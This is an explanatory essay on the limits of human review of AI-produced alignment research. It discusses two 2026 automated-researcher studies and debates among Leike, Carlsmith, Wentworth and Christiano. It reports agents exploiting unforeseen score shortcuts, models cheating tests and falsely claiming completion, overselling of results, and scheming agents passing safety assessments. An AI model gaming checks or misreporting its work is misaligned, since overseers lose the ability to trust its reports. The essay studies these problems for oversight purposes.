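# Independent human review of AI-produced alignment research and its limits

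## What AI alignment researchers produce and what independent review means

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and they test whether the systems do. They might look for a training method that stops a chatbot from agreeing with users who are wrong, or build a test that shows whether a model will assert, under pressure, something it otherwise treats as false. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports such experiments with little human direction.

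The argument for building AI agents that do alignment research is mostly about time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that learning to build superintelligence safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, that it may have to be done very fast, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. The obvious check on the agents' work is independent review, meaning assessment by people who did not produce the work and whose errors do not depend on those of its author. How much reviewers can check depends a good deal on what the agents give them. Two 2026 studies, both connected with a fellowship programme at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), show this.

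### April 2026: nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weak one. Researchers study this as a small version of a problem people may one day face, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

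The measure of success is "performance gap recovered", or PGR. It needs two reference points: the weak teacher's own performance, and the performance the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. PGR is the share of the distance between them that a method covers using the teacher's unreliable labels in place of the correct ones:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

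So if the teacher were right 60% of the time and the properly trained student 80%, a method that brought the student to 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. (Those figures are invented for the illustration.)

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The researchers prescribed no further procedure because a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents perform worse in earlier trials.

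The 0.97 score should be discounted somewhat. The agents could query the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, used for tuning, as Wen and colleagues concede. Some agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher, and none of the authors had predicted them. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries.

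The methods transferred unevenly to other settings. On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure, and performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their fairly quick implementation was the cause, and they may be right, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's judgements.

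Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested in that last trial the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78 and list another method at 0.93. The best method therefore seems never to have been tested in production. This is a small human error, but a reviewer would find it only by reading the technical write-up alongside the summary.

### August 2026: ten failures and 28 human rivals

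In the later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a broader target, giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, one at a time. The failures included sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), deception under pressure, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The agents worked on small open models of two to seven billion parameters, chosen because they still had plenty of room to improve.

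A run starts with four "librarian" agents, which survey the literature. Five AARs then work in parallel on the same failure. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of what the others have tried, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper, without results, on the one it ranked highest. Once an automated monitor has approved the code, the agent trains the target model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scores the trained model, the result goes up on the forum, and the agent starts a new session with a file of notes on its past attempts. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. A human reviewer could then look at the leaderboard, the code, the trained models and the many short papers.

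The score works much like PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring), it measures what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that doesn't improve the result on every benchmark gets zero. A method also has to pass a check that it has not badly damaged the model's general abilities.

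To test generalisation, the researchers held back one benchmark per failure that the agents never saw. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a model then grades the results. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements varied a lot, with the best method closing 82% of the gap on deception but about 26% on sycophancy.

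Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. The recruits had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The study team then implemented the ideas. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average.

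The paper states that "we do not treat this as a direct comparison", and that caution is justified. The humans submitted a plan without ever seeing a score, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' reported figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero, so the human result to beat was very low. The comparison mostly measures the advantage of many tries with feedback over one try without it. In a further experiment, runs starting from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both conditions had read the same human literature, so the result is little evidence of whether they could do without human ideas altogether.

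Another result from August matters for review because it comes close to a real product. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had used only about 2,400 training examples to produce a model that scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures.

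### What the score settled

Both studies judged success by a numerical score, not by a reviewer's opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner presented this as an advantage, writing that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The current version drops "Reliably" from the title and "objective" from that sentence, which now refers to evaluations that the authors specified in advance.

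*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer passes. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper calls others hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically wrong, not merely uncertain.

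Raising a PGR or a benchmark average is a well-defined task, but deciding whether the number measures something worth having is not. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a team of agents optimise against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads). The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% and minus 12% on two others for the same failure, which the agents had not been optimising. The agents had raised the score, as they were meant to, and the weakness lay in the choice of score. Scores can also depend on judgment, because on some benchmarks another language model grades the answers.

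Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Where human review can enter

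A reviewer can step in before an experiment runs, when the question, the measure and the rules can still be changed. In the August study, people reviewed each candidate benchmark this way. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses, and admitted the benchmark only if its answer key was accurate and it differed from the others in the set, drew out the failure in question and ran quickly enough. Every idea from a human researcher also went to another expert, who could approve, fix or reject it. The agents' proposals went to the automated monitor instead, because there were too many for people to check by rerunning each one.

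Once results have arrived, the reviewer can examine the code, logs and trained models to check whether the write-up describes the gain correctly. The unexpected shortcuts of April are a problem for this stage of review. None of the authors foresaw them, so a careful reading of the research plan would probably not have stopped them, and Anthropic concludes that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Running a method on fresh data is a strong check because it does not depend on anyone's reading of a report, but the data has to be really fresh. Wen and colleagues found that on the mathematics and coding tasks, some methods that exploited quirks of the dataset also did well on test data the team had set aside as different in kind.

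The last opportunity for review comes before anyone relies on the work in a safety decision. At this stage, the reviewer examines what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, used here to mean a judgement, based on many pieces of research, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. (Their own definition is narrower and concerns the probability that the system is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective.) The reviewer may accept every paper and still have to decide how much the papers show together. For example, someone might reasonably ask whether the 65% against 72% result in the Opus 4.8 experiment means that a developer could replace much of its alignment training with 2,400 examples. The audit score is not enough to tell, because it covers only the ten failures.

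Bowkis and colleagues expect humans' part of the work to shift towards this late stage. Early on, people set the targets and put the safety assessment together themselves. Later, as agents begin to invent their own measures and draft the assessments, people would act like a funding body that evaluates what its grant-holders submit.

### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several different things, and a reviewer may have one kind of independence without the others.

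Independence from the author is the most familiar kind. In the April study, the team that built the test environment also tuned the human baseline and checked the agents' entries. The team openly reported awkward findings, including the failed production trial, but a mistake in its test setup could have carried over into its checks of the results. The August study is not an outside replication either, since two of its three authors, Wen and Kirchner, also worked on the April study.

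A reviewer who had no part in the work can still depend on the author's account of it. Bowkis and colleagues list overselling incomplete work among the errors current models already make. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes related behaviour mainly to training that rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to check. The mini-papers in the August study guard against one form of this, because the agent has to describe its method before it sees a result and cannot revise the description afterwards. To catch other forms, the reviewer needs the code and the raw outputs.

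Human summaries need the same treatment. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that the methods largely preserve general capability. In the appendix, they report that instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and that their capability check would generally pass any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They also say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. That is a fair description, but someone who read only the abstract would not know it.

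Independence from the ideas that formed the author is harder to arrange. A reviewer at another institution who learned the field from the same papers may share the author's assumptions and not think to question them. The agents learned from those papers too, and in the August study they tended to settle on whichever method dominated the existing literature. The group of human researchers is also small. Chen and colleagues thank Bowkis for feedback on their paper, and Bowkis and colleagues thank Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, for feedback on theirs. This is good scholarly practice, but it also means that the leading critics of automated alignment research and the people who carry it out read each other's drafts.

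Another kind of independence is having no stake in the result. Anthropic employs some of the authors, sells the model that did the research and decides when to release the models that such research is meant to make safe. Even a person acting in good faith may stop looking for problems a little sooner when a salary or a launch date is at stake. An outside auditor avoids that pressure but often lacks access, and may have nothing to examine except the developer's own report.

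## The view that people can judge research they could not have produced

The best-known case for relying on human reviewers comes from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI before he co-wrote the April study at Anthropic. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he suggested that people could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, and then judge what it produced, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He wrote that he found it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. If that is true of researchers generally, a lab could ask a future language model for a million ideas and keep the best.

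### Leike's claim and how it changed

In December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike turned the remark into the general principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". Computer science has a formal version of this in the class of problems called NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of these problems, but most computer scientists believe that many of them have no quick method for finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the everyday example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and very little to check. Leike's other examples are less formal, such as football fans who can tell which team is winning and shoppers who can compare phones they could never build. He also points out that employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the work took, and argues that if those assessments were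 worthless, companies that skipped them would be outcompeting the rest.

The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike calls this incredibly high, but if each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, which is roughly normal for NeurIPS, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). On the same assumption, 77% agreement means that the second committee would reject nearly half of the papers the first one accepted. Leike is right that the reviews contain real signal, but the 77% figure overstates it. Two committees can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't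 show that they were right.

Leike didn't claim to have proved that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, and he listed exceptions to the general principle. One is that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Another is that shoppers can't test a food supplement without a laboratory, and many supplements on the market don't contain what is on the label. He was also unsure how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for instance when it would be unsafe to run a piece of code before reading it.

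How much easier evaluating research has to be than producing it depends on what the reviewer is for. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike described a strong version of his claim, in which people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He added that wrongly accepting a bad proposal matters much more than wrongly rejecting a good one, because a lab can always pay for more proposals. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer accepts nine of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The accepted proposals would then include nine good ones and about 50 bad ones. A stricter reviewer who accepts only five of the good proposals and one of the bad would leave a far more useful set.

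In 2022, Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, though he didn't rule it out for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He therefore wasn't counting on unaided reviewers to catch everything. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he repeated that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research".

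By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment and more specific about the limits of human judgement. In *Alignment is not solved*, he counts automated alignment research among the hard fuzzy tasks and reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise such tasks, with little progress. He doesn't think this has to delay automation, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits for the models Anthropic sells. For other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a detailed marking scheme and keep revising it until it is hard to game.

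That leaves research taste, the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. Leike proposes training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things, then filtering the findings and repeatedly replicating the most interesting ones. Replication would show whether an effect is real, but not whether it matters. Someone also has to decide which findings are interesting, which requires the missing taste.

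Leike's remaining reason for confidence is that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". This is plausible for an agent at roughly human level, but Leike expects it to get harder beyond that point, when people no longer understand what a model is doing on many tasks. In a post on X, he gave this difficulty as a reason the April study worked on weak-to-strong supervision, since progress there might let AARs work on fuzzier questions, where people can supervise only weakly. In 2022 he had treated people's ability to evaluate research as the thing that would make automation possible, but by 2026 he was using scores where he could get them and having the agents research the problem of weak human supervision.

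### Judging the work and judging its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defends a conditional version of the view, arguing that people are good at evaluating some kinds of alignment research and poor at evaluating others. He starts by distinguishing two kinds of evaluation. In output-focused evaluation, a reviewer examines the work itself, for example by reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims. In process-focused evaluation, the reviewer examines how the work was produced, which for the textbook would mean considering the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through.

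Most real judgements rest partly on the work itself and partly on beliefs about who produced it. Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who hears Bob's alibi for the night of a murder. The investigator believes it partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

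When a colleague hands over a research report with clean code, a full set of control experiments and a frank list of limitations, the thoroughness is reassuring partly because it probably took weeks of honest effort. An AI agent can produce a neat list of limitations in seconds, whether or not it looked for any. A reviewer who gives that list as much weight as a colleague's will trust the report too much.

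Carlsmith at first sets aside the possibility that the AI is trying to deceive anyone, and still finds three ways for evaluation to fail. The AI may produce work that appeals to the reviewer's biases, it may cheat in a way that earns a good evaluation, or the reviewer may have no idea how to judge the result.

### A number, an experiment and an argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. He calls one kind "number go up" research, which people judge mainly by whether a clear quantitative measure improved. They are good at this, provided they chose the right measure. Both of the 2026 agent studies were largely of this kind.

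In "normal science", the reviewer has to ask fuzzier questions, such as whether the experiment was well run, whether the proposed explanation fits the other data, and what else it predicts. Carlsmith still trusts human judgement here, because scientists in fields such as biology and physics have made a lot of clear progress and often reach consensus. He thinks they succeed mainly because they can test ideas against experiments and check mathematics with methods that work well even without a computer. Fields tend to struggle where these checks are harder to do. Neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

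Much of alignment research does well by this standard. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that language models become misaligned more broadly after researchers train them to write insecure code. A sceptic can quickly repeat that experiment, change the training data or look inside the model. Few biologists have that much control over what they study. But a reviewer who only reads the paper and never experiments on the model has little advantage over someone reading a paper about the brain.

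Carlsmith trusts people much less to judge conceptual research, which nobody can settle by experiment or proof at the time they have to judge it. Reviewers can only think and argue about the work before they decide. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last a very long time. The category depends on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

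Alignment research that is conceptual in this sense includes describing how a future AI system might become dangerous, comparing overall strategies, and criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith says that a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use, is also partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. An overall safety assessment involves the same work. So on Carlsmith's account, human judgement is least reliable close to the decision that matters most. Bowkis and colleagues start from a similar point but reach a more pessimistic conclusion.

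Carlsmith proposes first automating experimental research, which people can check fairly well, and using it to find out how to evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of help let those people catch them. He is also unsure that conceptual work will be much harder to automate in practice. Analytic philosophers often agree on whether a paper is good even when they disagree about its conclusion, although he finds even their level of disagreement worrying.

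### Whether people would recognise a solution

One argument, if sound, would remove most worries about human review. If human researchers could eventually solve the alignment problem without AI help, they must be able to evaluate alignment research well enough to recognise a solution. They should then be able to recognise the same solution when it comes from an AI agent. Leike argued that if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, human research is in trouble too, because a person who found the answer couldn't convince anyone else to use it.

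This argument is a good reply to anyone who trusts human research but dismisses AI research on the same questions as impossible to check. It is a weaker reason to trust the review of AI work, because it assumes that people could solve the problem alone. Leike himself said in 2022 that a complete solution may be beyond them. If it is, people would need AI help the most, and the argument would prove nothing.

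Carlsmith makes a different objection, that the argument shows at most that people can evaluate research by other people, where they usually have help from process-focused evidence. A researcher generally has good reason to think that a colleague, or the researcher's own past self, was trying to do good work and not merely to look good. With an AI agent, that evidence may be missing, so the reviewer has to rely more on the work itself. Redwood Research already reports overselling in current models, mostly on tasks that are large or hard for a program to check. Those are the tasks on which a human reviewer would most want to assume good faith, though the report is based on one researcher's experience and not a measurement.

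John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the same point with a counting argument. In the Alignment Forum discussion, he asked readers to picture every possible ten-page document that a human evaluator would consider a good alignment proposal. He expects only a tiny fraction of these to be good, because actually being good is an additional and complicated requirement. Another commenter illustrated the idea with invented figures of 2²⁰⁰ promising-looking proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ correct ones. With those figures, a system that picked at random among the promising proposals would almost never pick a correct one, and choosing the most impressive-looking one wouldn't help.

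Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has proposed having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, replied that this applies just as well to human authors. Taken literally, it implies that nearly everything people write about alignment is persuasive and wrong, which he thought was only "kind of true", since nobody picks documents at random. Wentworth answered that human authors can see how they reached their own conclusions and can show others enough of their thinking to earn some trust, whereas an AI's thinking might be so different that a human-looking explanation would be easier to fake than to follow. This moved the dispute back to Carlsmith's question of what a reviewer knows about the source, which counting documents can't answer.

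Leike worried that people might fail to convince each other of a correct solution. Wei Dai, another participant, thought the danger was instead that it would be too easy to convince people of a wrong one, because informal arguments often look good while hiding a flaw. His example was AES, a widely used encryption method. He guessed that inventing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort cryptographers had spent learning what makes such a method secure, including which attacks it must withstand. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. Christiano still thought it obvious that recognising a good encryption method is easier than inventing one. They can both be right, because Christiano assumed somebody who already has the background knowledge, while Dai included the effort of acquiring it. Alignment is a young field, so Dai's comparison seems more relevant.

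### Telling bad work from excellent work

Even if a reviewer can judge research much faster than its author can produce it, the judgement may not be precise enough for the decision. An experienced reader can often reject a terrible paper within an hour or two, but this mostly separates the bad papers from everything else. If a lab has to choose which of five respectable safety methods to rely on, the reviewer needs to tell the good from the excellent, and quickly spotting bad papers is little evidence of that ability. The NeurIPS figures support this, since two committees can agree on most rejections and still accept rather different sets of papers.

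Checking that a paper is competent doesn't show whether its main idea will hold up. Reviewers approved psychology papers whose findings later failed to replicate, after other psychologists had spent years building on them. So evaluating research may well be somewhat easier than producing it without being easy enough to make automated alignment research safe.

The objection has less force when mistakes do little harm. A lab with thousands of agents can explore many directions at once, and follow-up experiments will expose some of the ideas that looked better than they were. Reviewers can be generous when choosing what to explore next, but not when deciding whether a system is safe to release.

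### Wentworth's case against the principle

Wentworth also rejects the general principle behind Leike's view. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so NP problems can't show that checking is easier than solving in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

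Christiano replied that the customer doesn't have to accept every program. If the programmer hands over something baffling, the customer can send it back and ask for a version that obviously stops. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that nobody can be sure, it makes sense to ask for a taller one. Rejecting whatever you can't follow is good practical advice for a reviewer of AI research, but it doesn't help with work that seems clear and is wrong, because a reviewer only sends back what looks doubtful.

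Wentworth's next example was peer review. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. He argued more broadly that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a mistake. That is a reasonable standard for ordinary work, where people can correct mistakes later. Researchers would need to measure how good the chance is in practice and whether it is good enough for a safety decision.

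Christiano then reduced the reviewer's task from finding a flaw to confirming one. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to check a correct claim that the hole is in a particular place. Other people or AI systems could search for flaws, and the reviewer would only have to judge what they found. A commenter objected that you can fix one reported problem after another and still not know that the program is safe. Software engineers accept that uncertainty, partly because they can usually release a patch.

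In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find it bad in some way that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, since people don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for. He had raised the question of delegation in an earlier post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He still sees a significant chance that outsourcing most alignment work to AI will succeed, though he doesn't expect that sort of thing to work usually.

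The furniture is a weaker example than the halting problem. A fridge's hidden faults show that checking is hard, but Leike claimed only that checking is easier than making, and Wentworth would presumably find it even harder to build a better fridge. One commenter added that a shopper with limited time can make a good purchase without finding the best product. Wentworth's reply in the comments is more troubling for safety research. He said he couldn't verify even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his long-term values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. Similarly, a flawless proof that an AI system is "aligned" would be only as useful as its definition of alignment, and somebody would have to judge that definition without a further proof.

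It is hard to tell from examples how common such undetected failures are. Christiano had asked for cases of software flaws that remain hard to recognise even after somebody points them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly not notice such flaws, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. He suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure code. Christiano answered that he had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that even a layperson could see the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. He also suggested looking in areas where the truth comes out eventually. For example, if Alice says that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. That is a fair test for software, but for a claim that a safety method will still work on a much more capable model,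 the equivalent demonstration might come only after people have built that model and relied on the method.

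## The view that review will pass the errors that matter most

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research could pass extensive human checks, strongly suggest that the next AI model is safe, and still be catastrophically wrong, even if no AI system sabotages the work. They worry that a developer could wrongly believe it has aligned the next model. They set aside the case where people and agents never find a way to align it, because the developer would at least know that the effort had failed.

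The argument concerns non-scheming agents, but these can still sometimes cheat on a test, because an agent counts as scheming only if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

### How an assessment can go wrong without sabotage

The plan they criticise proceeds one generation of agents at a time. The current agents and human researchers work out how to align the next agent, and combine the evidence about it into an overall safety assessment. If the assessment shows a low enough risk, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. The assessment therefore has to cover both the chance that the new agent is scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after that. Supporters hope that if each step in capability is small, each generation will be able to align the next. But one overconfident assessment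 could put an untrustworthy agent on the team that writes the next assessment.

Writing an assessment involves at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. One is deciding what a measurement means, and the other is combining many uncertain results when the same mistake may affect several of them. The first is hard because a developer can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or probes that read a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about the behaviour that matters. Capabilities researchers have less trouble with this because they can usually measure the ability they want to improve.

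Tasks that seem well defined also require judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Pfau, one of the paper's authors, made the same point in a response to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, writing that a model makes dozens of such choices when it writes a new codebase, including what to plot and which patterns to flag, and that it isn't practical for people to double-check them all. Many of these choices probably don't matter much, but a reviewer who wants to check only the important ones has to work out which they are, and the choice of what to plot affects which anomalies the reviewer sees.

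Training can build human mistakes into the agents. Suppose human graders consistently overrate experiments with a certain flaw. An agent that learns from their grades will tend to produce the flaw, and later reviewers with the same bias will pass it. Adding more reviewers would average out careless mistakes but wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

A commenter who works on verifying "physical AI" replied to Bowkis and colleagues' summary of the paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each, which replaces one global judgement with many specific ones. The commenter conceded that this doesn't show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment or how to combine related pieces of evidence,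 which are the two tasks the paper emphasises.

### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers make systematic mistakes too, and whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or put huge effort into unproductive ones. The authors accept this but argue that errors in automated alignment research are likely to be harder to find than errors in human work. They give five reasons, each supported by other people's results or by argument alone, because the paper reports no experiment of its own.

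Their first reason is that AI systems are trained for human approval. When human ratings guide training, an agent learns to produce work that looks right to the raters. If the raters are good judges, most of that work is right. On a hard-to-supervise task, training tends to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they don't, and further training may make the remaining errors even harder to spot. They think this pressure is greater on AI systems than on human researchers, who also learn to please reviewers.

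Bowkis and colleagues cite good evidence that current models produce work that looks better than it is, including convincing but false mathematical proofs. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These tasks can't be completed honestly, so the rates don't estimate how often models would do this in ordinary research. The companies could also count these cases only because they caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The figures are evidence that models misreport their work. It is plausible that training concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers will miss them, but so far only argument supports this.

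The authors also expect agents to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming `scheming_test.py`, which would tip off the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. The example is hypothetical, but the authors also cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can recognise their own writing. A model might therefore recognise a test by its style, which a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. The unexpected shortcuts in the April study are more direct evidence, though the team did detect them. A strange mistake can be hard to predict but easy to see, and once reviewers have seen it they can look for it in later work.

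Correlated outputs are another concern. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and agents inherit the biases of the reward model their developer used to score their outputs during training. Pfau argues that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have great judgement. A thousand copies of one agent might not provide that variety. The paper does not measure how often agents make the same research mistake, or how they compare with human researchers. As long as people still evaluate the important results, they can instruct the agents to avoid a recurring mistake, but only once somebody has noticed it.

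The argument from volume is that agents producing far more research will make more errors in total, even if their error rate is no higher than a person's, and that hurried reviewers may miss more of them. The evidence cited for the effect of pressure on reviewers is a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt of studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. This is evidence, but it doesn't come from alignment research. A larger body of work is also harder to assess as a whole because the connections between its results are more complicated.

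Finally, people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. A way of aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. This is speculation about future systems, and the authors offer no present example. Pfau gives a reason to expect a gradual move in that direction. Today's models have good examples of how a clear explanation relates to its proof, because people have written many explanations of their own proofs. He expects these examples to become a weaker guide as models work beyond human ability.

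Christiano's advice to send back anything baffling would help here. A developer who followed it might reject a correct solution, but would at least know that it still didn't have one.

The paper says only that "it could be the case that" AI-generated alignment research contains more errors after human review than equivalent human work. It also predicts that errors will matter more when agents begin to design their own measures of success. If an agent invents a measure with a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect every later study that optimises for that measure.

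### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Even if reviewers caught every error in every paper, the overall safety assessment could still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If a reviewer treats them as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might assume the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has absorbed from its training text. If that theory does not fit the next agent, all ten papers could become much weaker evidence at once, even though each might be correct about what follows if the theory is true.

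The paper gives no figures, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, then reads ten studies of it. Each study is certain to give a reassuring result if the agent is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten (0.5¹⁰). Ten reassuring results should therefore lower the reviewer's estimate from 50% to about 0.1%.

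Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming agent would pass every study if it were. The agent's chance of passing all ten becomes:

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.101$$

The reviewer's estimate should then be 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. This is more than 90 times the first estimate, though the ten results are the same. Another 90 studies based on the same theory would leave the estimate at about 9%. A single study that tested the theory itself, and reduced the chance that it was wrong from 10% to 1%, would lower the estimate to about 1%.

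The calculation is easy because the reviewer knows about the shared theory and can attach a probability to it. In practice, some connections will be obvious, such as two papers using the same technique to look inside a model, and others will be unknown. Papers can also depend on each other as a group even when no two of them appear to. Similarly, if you toss two coins, knowing how one landed doesn't help you predict whether they match, but knowing how both landed settles it. A reviewer who compared papers only in pairs could miss a connection like that. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent became able to influence its own training, all the papers that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

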